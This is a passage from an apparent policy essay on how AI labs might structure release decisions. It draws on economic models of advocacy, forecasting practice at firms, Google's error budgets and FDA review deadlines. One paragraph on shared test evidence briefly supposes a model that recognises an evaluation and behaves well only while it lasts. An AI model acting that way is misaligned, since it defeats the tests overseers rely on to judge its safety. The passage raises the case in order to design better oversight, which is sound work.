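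Suppose a search costs $10,000 of effort and succeeds 60% of the time, and the company pays one reviewer a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the limited release. A reviewer who looks only for reasons to hold earns the bonus 60% of the time. A reviewer who looks for reasons on both sides earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The second reviewer does twice the work for a smaller chance of the bonus. A larger bonus makes the second search even less attractive. Paying for the limited release as well doesn't help, because the reviewer could collect that money without searching.

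The same holds for any pair of bonuses. Let a be the larger bonus and b the smaller, both measured against the pay for a limited release. Once the reviewer is already searching for the evidence that earns a, a second search changes expected pay by:

x(1 − x)b − x²a

By doing a second search, the reviewer gains bonus b if only that search succeeds, but loses bonus a if both searches succeed and cancel out. If each search's chance of success, x, is at least one half, the expected net gain can't be positive, so it can't cover the cost of the second search. If x is lower, the company can get one person to do both searches, but at a high price. At x = 40%, the bonus has to be 12.5 times the cost of a search, and the company pays an average of $60,000 for $20,000 of work.

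The company could instead give each search to a different person and pay each of them only when their own side wins. With x back at 60%, an advocate wins when their search succeeds and the other fails, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about $41,700 is just enough to make the search worthwhile. Each advocate earns $10,000 on average, so the company pays only what the two searches cost.

A safety reviewer at a lab can easily end up in the neutral searcher's position. If the reviewer spends one month finding a dangerous ability and another finding that a safeguard blocks it, the launch decision doesn't change. A manager who looks only at the outcome may doubt that the reviewer did much in those two months.

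But Tirole notes that a manager who can recognise good evidence can do as well by paying one searcher for each piece of it, at K/x or about $16,700 here, as by hiring two advocates. He also thinks that real careers mix the two kinds of reward, since people close to a decision remember who made a good case. That weakens the argument for advocates wherever the decider is an expert, but may not remove it. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts based on the information itself and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

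### What each side leaves out

So far, we have assumed that the decider sees everything anyone finds. If a lone reviewer can hide evidence, they again have a reason to search both sides, because the second search gives them another chance to find something. Searching both sides now earns the bonus 84% of the time, compared with 60% for searching one. But 36% of the time the reviewer finds both pieces of evidence and hides one, and the decider then releases widely or holds when the full evidence supported a limited release.

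Advocates also hide evidence, but with the opposite result. A danger owner's team trying to break a safeguard may discover that the safeguard works very well, and the team gains nothing by reporting this. If the delay owner's team has found nothing, the limited release continues even though the case for widening it was good. Tirole calls this a lack of decisiveness. A lab with two advocates should therefore watch for limited releases that never end.

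How much a decider can learn from people who leave things out depends on what the decider already knows. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies parties who can omit facts but can't invent them, because the decider can check their claims. For example, a sceptical chief executive who knows that the company tested whether a model helps with biological weapons will assume the worst if the head of product doesn't mention the result. A head of product with any better result therefore has a reason to report it, so the chief executive learns the result without an opposing advocate.

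That reasoning fails if the chief executive doesn't know that the test took place. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to help a naive or poorly informed decider. It helps much more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then wants to report what the other wants to omit. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom*, this requires that both parties know the same things, that both have evidence the decider can verify, and that one of them wants the decision a naive decider would make with all the facts.

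Opposed advocates help far less if nobody can check their claims. In one class of models where experts can say anything without penalty, two extremists reveal nothing, so consulting two experts is useful only if at least one is fairly moderate.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that adding a party can leave the decider worse off, even if the parties want opposite things. This can happen when disclosing information is costly, because each additional party then makes the others disclose less. When concealing information is costly instead, each additional party makes the others disclose more.

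A lab can influence how hard it is to disclose or conceal a test result. Requiring a forty-page report before a result counts makes disclosure laborious. Hiding a result is difficult if the company automatically logs every test and lets both owners read the log. Appointing two owners without making disclosure easier or concealment harder could make matters worse.

Forcing people to disclose everything can discourage them from running tests, though. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, point out that someone who wants to influence a decider gains nothing on average from a test whose result they must report. The test in the earlier worked case flags the model about 7% of the time, which raises the probability of danger from 3% to 33%, and otherwise lowers it to 0.65%, so the average is still 3%. A person who merely wants the decider to be more worried has no reason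 to run it. Xu and Suen find that greater freedom to conceal can therefore bring out more information, partly because a decider who hears nothing grows suspicious. A lab could make the most important tests compulsory so that running them doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* finds that a decider may even do better with a single biased expert than with two opposed ones. When experts have to invest in information they can hide, each of them acquires less if others are also looking. The experts in that model simply care what the decider believes, whereas in Tirole's model the employer sets the rewards so that both keep searching. Putting a known optimist and a known pessimist on a committee reproduces the first model, because it doesn't by itself create those rewards.

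### Who should look first

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) extends the model to cases where one side finds evidence while the other is still searching. Once the danger owner has found evidence for a hold, the delay owner can win at most a limited release. If the delay owner gains nothing from a limited release, they have no reason to keep searching.

The company can keep both advocates working by rewarding the compromise. If a further search has a one-in-three chance of success, the reward for a compromise has to be three times the cost of a search, and the reward for an outright win six times. Some of that money goes to people who happened to do nothing. Having the advocates search in turn avoids this waste, because the company can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found. But it also either delays the decision or reduces the amount of searching,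 and a lab close to a launch will be tempted to search less.

The default decision can determine which advocate should search first. Beniers and colleagues describe a model by Rotemberg and Saloner in which a firm prefers to extend its existing production. Its sales department looks first for reasons to introduce a new product, and the production department responds only if sales finds some. By the same reasoning, a lab that ships unless someone objects should start with the danger owner, and a lab that holds until someone makes a case for release should start with the delay owner. If the first search finds nothing, the lab can skip the second.

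### Both must approve, or either may

Some companies treat reviewers as voters instead of advocates. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compared a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, where any one unit can approve it. It showed that the way an organisation combines its members' judgments affects which errors it makes, even when its members' ability stays the same.

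Suppose each of two reviewers approves 80% of safe releases and 20% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 64% of safe releases (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of dangerous ones (0.2 × 0.2) pass. If one approval is enough, a release is blocked only when both reviewers refuse it, so 96% of safe releases and 36% of dangerous ones pass.

The table applies these figures to the earlier worked case, in which the model has a 3% chance of being dangerous and a needless hold costs $10 million. Losses are in millions of dollars.

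| Rule | Safe releases approved | Dangerous releases approved | Expected loss if a dangerous release costs 990 | Expected loss if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Both must approve | 64% | 4% | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Either may approve | 96% | 36% | 11.1 | 1.5 |

Neither rule is better in general. With these reviewers, requiring both approvals is better exactly when the company would hold under the threshold rule without any review. The rules differ only when the reviewers disagree, and a split vote is equally likely for a safe model and a dangerous one (32% each), so it leaves the probability of danger unchanged at 3%.

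In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were the more plausible ones. They were considering economic projects in general, and a failed product usually loses little more than the money invested in it. A dangerous model could do far more damage, which favours requiring both approvals. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, found that usually neither pure structure is the best available.

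A decider who hears the reviewers' reasons can do better than either rule. If one reviewer refused because of a failed test and the other approved without having seen it, knowing this makes the split vote informative. But extra review takes time, which Sah and Stiglitz list among the drawbacks of committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988).

The arithmetic also doesn't hold if the voters are advocates. A delay owner who does the job single-mindedly will vote for almost every release, and a danger owner will vote against almost every one. If a release needs both approvals, the danger owner then makes the decision, and if it needs only one, the delay owner does. This is another reason to have a separate decider make the final choice.

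### Two reviewers, one set of tests

The results in the table depend mostly on the reviewers being independent. If both reviewers read the same test results in the same way, they approve the same models. Both rules then let through 80% of safe releases and 20% of dangerous ones, just as one reviewer would, and the expected loss goes back to 7.9.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers rely on some of the same evidence. Suppose this leads them to the same judgment in half of all cases, and they judge independently in the rest. If both must approve, 72% of safe releases and 12% of dangerous ones pass. The expected loss is 6.3, so adding the second reviewer reduces the loss by half as much as it would if the two always judged independently.

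A model that recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts could cause this kind of shared mistake. Ten reviewers who all read the clean result would be no more likely to catch the problem than one. Someone who built a different test, or studied how the model behaved in a limited release, would help more than another reviewer of the same result.

Shared evidence still helps catch people who misreport it. *On the bright side of correlation information transmission* (Battaggion and Karakoç, 2022) models a decider who consults two experts without knowing how biased they are. Honest reporting is generally harder to sustain when the experts' information is correlated, but high correlation can discipline a strongly biased expert. A lab could give both owners the same basic results, so that each can correct the other, and let each commission further tests.

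### Experiments with students and referees

In the models, people search only as long as they gain from it. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this assumption with 104 first-year law students. The students acted as lawyers in a case about a man who had stabbed a friend during a tavern fight and pleaded self-defence. They bought facts with points, at a rising price, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half were told to win for one party, and part of their pay depended on the verdict. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair decision, and their pay didn't depend on it. The experiment also varied whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable.

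Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral students when most of the facts were against them, but not when the facts were balanced or favourable. With 25% of the facts in their favour, partisans facing another partisan bought an average of 27.5 facts, while neutral students facing neutral opponents bought 19.

On an uneven case, the averages for two partisans add up to 44.5 facts, compared with 42.5 for two neutral students. Opposition changed who did the searching much more than it changed the total amount. The neutral students were also more diligent than the advocacy model would predict, perhaps because they took their instructions seriously.

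The partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side. They scored between 0.81 and 0.97 on a bias index, where 0 means students handed over the same mix of facts they had found and 1 is the strongest bias. The neutral students scored between 0.01 and 0.15. Partisans hid slightly less when they faced another partisan.

Together, these habits can make the evidence look more balanced than it is. If the two partisans in the uneven case had handed over only the facts that favoured them, about 35% of what the judge saw would have supported the weaker side, when only 25% of all the facts did. At a lab, this would make a nearly harmless model look more controversial than it is, and a plainly dangerous one look more defensible.

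Michael Block and colleagues (2000) tested whether the truth came out under two procedures. In the adversarial one, two opposing parties gathered and presented the facts, and a referee listened and decided. In the inquisitorial one, the referee ran the inquiry and treated the parties as witnesses with a stake in the outcome. One party, whom the researchers called Mr. Wrong, deserved to lose and held the information that showed it.

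When only Mr. Wrong knew the hidden information, the inquisitorial referee uncovered it more often and decided more accurately. When the researchers gave his opponent, Mr. Right, a clue about it, the adversarial version did better. An advocate is useful when they know enough to ask the damaging question. Milgrom and Roberts concluded something similar about deciders.

Block and colleagues' data also show how people decide when the damaging fact stays hidden. Shin argued in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. Block and Parker (2000) tested a related prediction in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* and found that the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. Referees in the adversarial version were more inclined to divide the disputed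 amount equally. Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts this tendency towards the middle.

Later results are more favorable to competition. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that competition between two expert witnesses led them to tell the truth and improved decisions. In *Information Gatekeepers*, opponents bought more evidence when their own costs were low and the other side's were high. They bought too much evidence more often than too little, and learned little over 40 rounds.

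None of these experiments closely resembles a launch decision. The participants disputed facts that the experimenters already knew, for small stakes and usually for less than an afternoon, whereas nobody at an AI lab knows the right answer about a new model in advance. The experiments are better evidence about what people hide and who searches for information than about how often an approval body would be right.

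### Which conditions a lab meets

Evidence about danger is fairly easy for labs to check, because a second team can rerun a test, read the transcripts and try the attack. Evidence about delay is harder to check, because it concerns what customers would have done with a model they didn't have. Until somebody measures what customers lose by waiting, the person who answers for delay would be making claims that the decider can't verify, and opposed advocates are least useful in that situation.

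Labs can also limit a release, which gives them the middle option that Dewatripont and Tirole's model requires. But the model's result depends on each advocate gaining from a win. Executives who run products already gain from a launch, while the members of OpenAI's advisory group, whom the leadership appoints, may gain nothing from a well-argued case for a hold.

Access to evidence is a bigger problem. Safety staff know which dangerous abilities they tested for and which tests they abandoned, while product staff know how users responded. Either group could be in Mr. Wrong's position, holding a fact that the other doesn't know to ask about. A shared register of every test, including unfinished ones, would give each side the kind of clue that made the adversarial procedure work.

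Unequal budgets matter because advocates present their best evidence rather than typical evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a decider who relies on the most favourable evidence from each side with a neutral one who averages all the evidence, and finds that neither always does better. Suppose test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one side presents its highest score, the other presents its lowest, and the decider takes the midpoint. If each side can afford nine tests, the presented scores average 0.9 and 0.1, so the midpoint averages 0.5, which is the true mean. If the side that wants high scores can afford nine tests and the other only one, the midpoint averages 0.7.

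Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure is cheaper for any given level of justice, but that the inquisitorial one may still be better because the state controls all the spending on investigation. A lab has an advantage over a court because it pays for both sides and can give them equal budgets.

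A difference in skill is harder to fix. Suppose the danger owner's searches succeed 60% of the time and the delay owner's 20%. The danger owner wins outright 48% of the time and the delay owner only 8%. To make a $10,000 search worthwhile, the company would have to offer the danger owner about $21,000 for a win and the delay owner $125,000. Labs that have spent years learning to test for danger and have barely begun to measure delay could have a gap like this.

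All of these arrangements can fail if one side controls the schedule. OpenAI's leadership can decide without waiting for its advisory group, and whoever sets a launch date also decides when the search for dangers ends. A safety team that can postpone its report indefinitely can likewise hold up a launch.

Still, advocates probably help more at a large lab than at a small one. Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, argues that a decision-maker with wide discretion needs evidence gathered by the interested parties. Iossa and Palumbo, in *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision-Maker*, add that appeals are a better check on a self-serving decision-maker when the parties supply the evidence. The chief executive of a large lab has wide discretion, and a board that can reverse the decision needs a record that the chief executive didn't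 write. In a small company whose founder reads every test result and can tell careful work from careless, one well-paid neutral reviewer may find as much as two advocates.

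## What does cross-functional planning show about consensus between rival departments?

After two advocates have made their cases, a company still has to make one decision. Manufacturers face a similar problem every month when they forecast how much customers will buy. Sales, production and finance each gain from a forecast that errs in their favour, but the factory can follow only one plan. At some companies, the departments have agreed on a fairly accurate forecast even though their incentives stayed opposed. These companies could soon tell from sales figures who had been right, an advantage that AI labs mostly lack.

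### Why departments forecast differently

Marketing directors lose sales when a product runs out, so they tend to want a high forecast. Production directors get blamed for unsold stock, so they tend to want a low one. Finance directors may want a forecast that fits the revenue the company has promised investors. Researchers call this kind of tendency a functional bias.

The direction of forecast bias depends on what the company rewards. In *Mind the Gap between Demand and Supply*, Protzner studied the Latin American unit of a drinks company, given the pseudonym BevCo. Marketing staff, whose pay depended on their brands' sales and market share, made forecasts that were too high. Sales staff made forecasts that were too low, because the company based their sales targets on the forecast and a low target was easier to meet.

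*Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts* (Oliva and Watson, 2009) separates intentional biases, which come from incentives and power within the company, from unintentional ones, which come from gaps in information and procedure. For example, a production planner who hasn't heard about next month's promotion will forecast too little demand, however honest they are and however the company pays them.

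Pay doesn't fully explain the intentional biases either. *Coordinating judgmental forecasting* (2018) describes an experiment in which departmental roles alone led people to bias their forecasts by 8%. Adding rewards tied to the role raised the bias to 14%. If the same holds at AI companies, ending launch bonuses would not make a head of product neutral about launches.

### The Leitax case

Oliva and Watson's 2009 study followed a consumer electronics company that they call Leitax. At first, its sales, operations and finance departments each made their own forecast. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Crowd Wiser*, the departments swapped spreadsheets with different assumptions buried in them and shared other news in the hallways. A manager who saw two different forecasts couldn't easily tell whether the departments disagreed about customers or had assumed different prices.

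Leitax then introduced a new process:

1. An independent group took charge of the forecasting process. INSEAD Knowledge writes that such a group should work apart from the departments and earn its rewards for accuracy alone.
2. The departments put their information and assumptions into a shared file, in a set format.
3. Each department made its own forecast from the shared file before the departments met.
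4. The departments met to agree on a final number. INSEAD Knowledge describes this number as a weighted average, in which departments with better records counted for more.

Oliva and Watson distinguish between managing the forecasting process and generating the forecast. If the group had issued its own forecast, the departments would have had a new rival to argue with. By managing the process, the group could insist that everyone state their assumptions and let the departments disagree about what followed from them.

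*Cross‐functional alignment in supply chain planning* (Oliva and Watson, 2011), a further study of Leitax, reports that accuracy rose from 58% to 88%. INSEAD Knowledge gives the later figure as 85%. It also reports that Leitax cut its stock from $55 million to $23 million and increased the number of times it replaced its stock each year from 12 to 26.

The shared file matters because averaging works well only when everyone has roughly the same information. Suppose two reviewers at an AI lab both start from a 3% chance that a model is dangerous. Each then finds a separate, independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 10%. Their average estimate is 10%, but someone who had seen both pieces would put the chance at about 29%. If the reviewers shared their evidence first, both would arrive at about 29% and the average would be right.

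INSEAD Knowledge also describes a statistical correction called extremising, which pushes the average further from the starting estimate. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a US intelligence forecasting tournament, used it with great success. But the team used the results of past forecasts to decide how far to push the average, and a lab has few such results for dangerous releases.

The Leitax case shows that rival departments can produce a good shared forecast, and gives a believable account of how. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the new process, because there was no comparison with a similar company that kept the old one. Companies tend to reform their forecasting after an unusually bad period, and some recovery would probably have followed anyway. Leitax also introduced the independent group, the shared file and the separate forecasts together, so nobody can say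 which contributed most. A lab that copied only one of them might benefit very little.

The new process also had weaknesses. Oliva and Watson found that a system designed to deal with existing biases will generate new ones. In an example from INSEAD Knowledge, a department could put false information in the shared file to spoil the others' forecasts and increase its own weight. The independent group therefore has to check what goes into the file, which makes the group expensive and a possible bottleneck. At a lab, checking every assumption before a launch could itself cause needless delay.

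### Agreeing while incentives stay opposed

Oliva and Watson's 2011 study found that the departments at Leitax coordinated their plans even though their formal incentives did not support it. This is useful for the two-owner proposal, which depends on the danger owner and the delay owner continuing to care about different errors. Paying both owners for the same thing to reduce functional bias could weaken that difference.

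The study examines three qualities of a planning process: whether the departments have the facts they need (information quality), whether they draw sound conclusions from those facts (procedural quality), and whether their plans fit together when they carry them out (alignment quality). Oliva and Watson argue that alignment can matter more than the other two.

In manufacturing, agreement on a forecast can matter more than its accuracy. If customers would buy 1,000 cameras, a company that makes and promotes 900 loses some sales. A company that correctly forecasts 1,000 does worse if its factory managers distrust the forecast and make 600 while the sales staff promise 1,000. A safety judgment is different, because everyone at a lab could agree that a dangerous model was safe and then carry out the release flawlessly. Coordination between departments is valuable to a lab mainly after the decision,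 when product staff have to respect a hold or a limit on access that they argued against.

BevCo, the drinks company, offers a partial check on the Leitax case because it tried two reforms in turn. In April 2008 its general manager moved responsibility for the forecast from marketing to the supply chain department, which had the strongest interest in accuracy. Average accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, but Protzner found that the other departments had not changed how they forecast; the supply chain department just had more power to overrule them.

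As a result, the other departments second-guessed the forecast and failed to provide their figures on time. A supply chain manager told Protzner that "we became more like the enemy rather than a partner". The company's directors also changed the agreed forecast in most months, and a brand manager complained that this wasted hours of analysis. Members of an AI lab's approval body may also stop preparing carefully if leadership usually ignores what they agree on. Whoever overrules the body could limit the damage by explaining which part of its evidence or reasoning they rejected.

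In April 2010 BevCo began combining its departments' forecasts by formula. Each department entered its forecast and assumptions in a database without seeing the others' forecasts. The formula gave more weight to departments that had been more accurate over the previous six months. In one example, departments with past accuracies of 98%, 96% and 97% received weights of 36%, 29% and 35%. The formula combined their forecasts of 20,000, 20,500 and 20,300 into one of about 20,250. The departments discussed a product only if their forecasts were far apart.

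Under the formula, a department that exaggerated this month would have less influence later. Forecast accuracy fell at first and then improved, even though the company was selling more products. The combined forecast did not always beat every department's own. But the departments no longer had to fight over each number, and they spent more of their meetings on new products and longer-term plans.

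Protzner reports that marketing and sales also became more committed to the process, although the company had not changed their formal incentives. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on accuracy, because Protzner interviewed only three successive demand planners and the manager in charge of planning, and the main interviewee had introduced the formula. The company surveyed the other departments, but only before the change.

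The experiment in *Coordinating judgmental forecasting* also tested weights based on past accuracy, which only halved the biases. Not all companies that hold regular planning meetings get results like those at Leitax. *Sales and Operations Planning (S&OP)* (Ambrose and Rutherford, 2016), a study of the teams that do this work, starts from the agreement among experts that the approach has failed to deliver the expected benefits.

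### What discussion adds to an average

*Influence of differentiated roles on group forecasting accuracy* (Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım, 2011) tested whether discussion between departments produces more accurate forecasts than averaging their separate ones. Önkal and colleagues divided 72 business students into groups of three, each with a marketing director, a production director and a forecasting executive. The instructions told the marketing directors that high forecasts motivate sales staff, the production directors that optimism had filled the warehouse with unsold goods, and the forecasting executives that their computer system was as accurate as the data allowed.

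Working alone, the students first forecast sales of 20 products. They then discussed 20 other products with their group and agreed on a forecast for each. In both stages, the researchers gave them a forecast to start from. Eight groups received the computer's real forecasts, eight received forecasts that the researchers had raised by 15%, and eight received forecasts lowered by 15%.

The roles biased the students' forecasts as intended. When the students worked alone from the real forecasts, the marketing directors forecast 8.9% too high on average, the production directors 9.4% too low, and the forecasting executives only 0.5% too high. These three errors average almost exactly zero, but without the production directors the average would have been 4.7% too high. An approval body with an advocate for only one side could similarly lean toward that side, even if its other members were neutral.

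Biases that cancel out across many products can still leave large errors on each one. The table shows the average size of the errors, whether too high or too low. The starting errors differ slightly between the two columns because the students forecast different products in each stage.

| Starting forecast | Error before and after averaging separate forecasts | Error before and after discussion |
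|---|---|---|
| Computer's real forecast | 12.5% → 13.8% | 11.4% → 11.5% |
| Raised by 15% | 19.8% → 18.0% | 19.7% → 17.6% |
| Lowered by 15% | 17.3% → 16.0% | 17.1% → 13.1% |

When the starting forecast was good, discussion left it about as accurate as before, while averaging the students' separate forecasts made it worse. When the starting forecast was too low, discussion removed about 70% of the extra error. When it was too high, discussion removed only about a quarter and did no better than averaging. The students seem to have been reluctant to lower an encouraging number, even though they had been told the chief executive was worried about optimism.

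This suggests that it matters who writes the first draft. If a lab's product team drafts the estimate of residual risk and sets it too low, a meeting may correct less of the error than if the draft were too high. The lab could avoid this by having both owners write their own estimates before either sees a draft.

The discussion always came second, so the students may have improved with practice. They may also have been tired after almost three hours and ready to agree. They earned course credit for taking part but nothing for accuracy, and Önkal and colleagues suspect that some concentrated on playing their roles.

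Önkal and colleagues also asked the students to rate their agreement with each group forecast from 1 to 5. Agreement was generally high. The forecasting executives agreed significantly more than the marketing and production directors, who did not differ significantly from each other. This is a limited test of commitment because nobody had to make or sell anything based on the forecast, and a production director who accepts a number in a classroom might still quietly build less at work.

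Real meetings have also produced less encouraging results. Önkal and colleagues describe a field study of four British companies by Fildes and others, in which groups from several departments adjusted a computer's forecasts. The groups were persistently optimistic and made many small changes that did not improve accuracy. Many of the professional forecasters said that they lacked standing in the meetings. In the experiment, by contrast, the rules banned group leaders and required everyone to agree. A safety team that has good evidence but little standing may have more in common with the British forecasters than with the students. (How members should discuss evidence and vote is a larger subject, which a later section covers.)

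### Google's error budget

Google found a way to settle a similar conflict without a meeting for each decision. Its software developers want to release new features quickly, while reliability engineers want services to stay up, and new releases often cause failures. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a rule that ties both goals to one number, called an error budget.

The company first decides how reliable a service needs to be, for example that it should work 99.9% of the time. The service may then be down for about 43 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days. Developers can keep releasing features while some of this downtime budget remains. If one faulty release causes 15 minutes of downtime and another causes 20, they have about 8 minutes left and good reason to test the next release carefully. Once they have used up the budget, they stop releasing features and work on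 reliability, with exceptions for urgent fixes.

The rule also exposes excessive caution. If a service uses only 2 of its 43 minutes month after month, the developers can argue that they should release faster or spend less effort on testing. Reliability engineers can't answer that any downtime is too much, because they have already agreed to the target. Both sides still want different things, but they have less to argue about because a monitoring system measures how much of the budget is left.

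An AI lab could use error budgets for frequent, reversible failures. For example, it could set separate limits on how often a safety filter blocks harmless requests and how often it misses mildly harmful ones. If the filter blocked too many harmless requests, the lab would have to fix that before adding new restrictions. The delay owner could then cite a measured error instead of making a general complaint about caution.

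A budget of this kind doesn't suit rare catastrophes. Downtime comes in small amounts, which warn the developers before the budget runs out, and engineers can usually restore the service. A catastrophe can use up the whole budget at once. Suppose each of a lab's releases has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The lab would still have about a 61% chance of making 50 releases without one, and its budget would look untouched throughout. Under Google's rule, it would have grounds to release faster.

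The lab could instead set a yearly limit on estimated risk and subtract each release's estimated contribution. This would keep many small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. But the amount left under the limit would depend on the advocates' estimates. A delay owner could make room for another launch by arguing an estimate down from 0.3% to 0.1%, and no monitoring system could determine which figure was right.

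### When nobody finds out who was right

BevCo forecast monthly sales for about 70 products, which gave it roughly 840 chances a year to compare a forecast with actual sales. A lab has far fewer chances to check its forecasts, because it releases only a few major models a year and, if all goes well, none of them causes a catastrophe.

Suppose the danger owner thinks each release has a 3% chance of disaster, and the delay owner thinks the chance is 0.5%. The lab then makes 20 releases without a disaster. The probability of this was 54% by the danger owner's estimate and 90% by the delay owner's. After what could be several years of launches, the record favours the delay owner's estimate by less than two to one.

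BevCo's formula would make matters worse if a lab applied it to catastrophic risk. After each uneventful launch, the person who gave the lowest estimate would appear the most accurate and gain influence over the next decision. The danger owner would lose influence even if their 3% estimate was exactly right, and might have little left by the time a disaster vindicated them.

Labs can check some of the smaller predictions that go into a judgment, such as how soon outsiders will break a safeguard or how many customers will use a new feature. Weighting forecasts by their source's past accuracy could work for those. But a lab can check most of them only by releasing the model, so the forecasts behind a decision to delay release are the hardest to test.

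## What happened in other fields when one error was given an owner?

Drug regulators, banks and NASA have made many more approval decisions than AI labs, and each has at some point added protection against one kind of error. Deadlines made US drug reviews much faster, but drugs approved at the last minute may have been somewhat less safe. At a European bank, risk managers who had to approve the riskier mortgages cut defaults by more than half, but probably also refused many people who would have repaid. NASA gave its safety and engineering chiefs a formal vote, which put their objections on record but didn't settle who had to prove what. None of them gave each error its own owner with equal standing, so each case is evidence about only half of the two-owner proposal.

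### A deadline for drug reviews

Until 1992, officials at the FDA had good reason to fear approving a harmful drug and much less reason to fear delaying a good one. That year Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months of an application, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

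No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, and they don't make any one official answer for delay. But anyone can count how often the agency misses them, so its delays are harder to overlook. The FDA can also meet a deadline by rejecting an application, because the deadline is only for making a decision.

The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the faster reviews can't be credited to the deadlines alone. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that the law's critics thought the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it judged, a danger discussed in a later section.

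In a 2005 working paper, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, the economists Philipson, Berndt and colleagues compared what patients gained from faster access to drugs with what they lost in safety. The paper was an early version of *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). They estimated that faster access was worth 180,000 to 310,000 life-years (extra years of life for one person), and that unsafe drugs cost at most about 56,000. They call the second figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every safety withdrawal since the law that sped up access took effect to that law, and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

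Even the lowest estimate of the gain is more than three times the highest estimate of the loss. However, the gain is an economic benefit that the researchers converted into life-years, not a count of patients who lived longer. The highest estimate of the loss could also be too low, because it leaves out harmful drugs that stayed on the market and depends on good data about those that were withdrawn. Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, had so many users that a mistake about that one drug could change the total considerably.

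### Approvals just before the deadline

An average can hide what happens to the reviews that are hardest to finish on time. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied when the FDA approved each drug with a new active ingredient between 1950 and 2004. They reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

The FDA replied that the researchers had made mistakes in their data. Carpenter agreed, corrected them and added more recent data, but said that the FDA's own records also contained errors, as KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives both sets of figures. A severe problem here means that the FDA required a black-box warning, its strongest, or that the drug left the market.

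| Drugs approved 1993–2005 | Severe problems, original figures | Severe problems, corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the deadline (88 drugs) | 14% | 15% |
| At other times (226 drugs) | 3% | 5% |

After the corrections, the ratio between the two groups was three, down from nearly five. In the corrected figures, about 13 of the 88 last-minute drugs had severe problems, compared with the four or so expected at the rate for the other drugs. The finding depends on this difference of roughly nine drugs, so a few faulty records could matter.

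It's also unclear how many of those nine problems the deadline caused. Reviewers may finish the straightforward applications early and still be working on the doubtful ones when the deadline arrives. In that case, those drugs would have had more problems even if the FDA had taken another six months. And a black-box warning doesn't mean the approval was wrong, since a drug with a serious side effect can still be worth taking.

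Philipson and Carpenter could both be right. Most patients may have gained from faster reviews while a few hurried approvals did more harm than they should have. In that case the FDA should keep the deadline but make it easy to extend when a reviewer can say what evidence is missing and how long it will take to collect. The 90% target already allows one review in ten to run late.

An AI lab with a deadline for safety reviews could make the same comparison by checking whether releases approved in the last few days before the deadline cause more incidents than the others. It would need to count small releases, such as new features and updates, because releasing 88 major models would take decades.

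### A standard that varies with the disease

A deadline changes how long the FDA takes, but not how much evidence it demands. By custom, a drug passes a trial only if a useless drug would have had no more than a 2.5% chance of doing so well by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculate a different limit for each disease. Their method has three steps:

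1. Estimate how much harm each error does to patients. A useless drug exposes them to side effects, while refusing a good one leaves them with the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo base the relative harms on data from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the US.
2. For each possible pass mark, work out how often a useless drug would pass the trial and how often a good one would fail.
3. Multiply the probability of each error by its harm, add the results, and choose the pass mark with the lowest total.

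In the simplest case, half of the drugs that reach a trial work and half are useless. The best pass mark is then:

c = d/2 + ln(R)/d

Here d is a good drug's expected result and c is the result a drug needs to pass, both in standard errors. R is the harm from approving a useless drug divided by the harm from refusing a good one. If a trial passes 90% of good drugs at the usual 2.5% limit, d is about 3.24 and the best limits are as follows.

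| Harm from approving a useless drug, relative to refusing a good one (R) | Useless drugs that pass | Good drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as great | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3 times as great | 2.5% | 10% |
| Equal | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| One-tenth as great | 18% | 1.0% |

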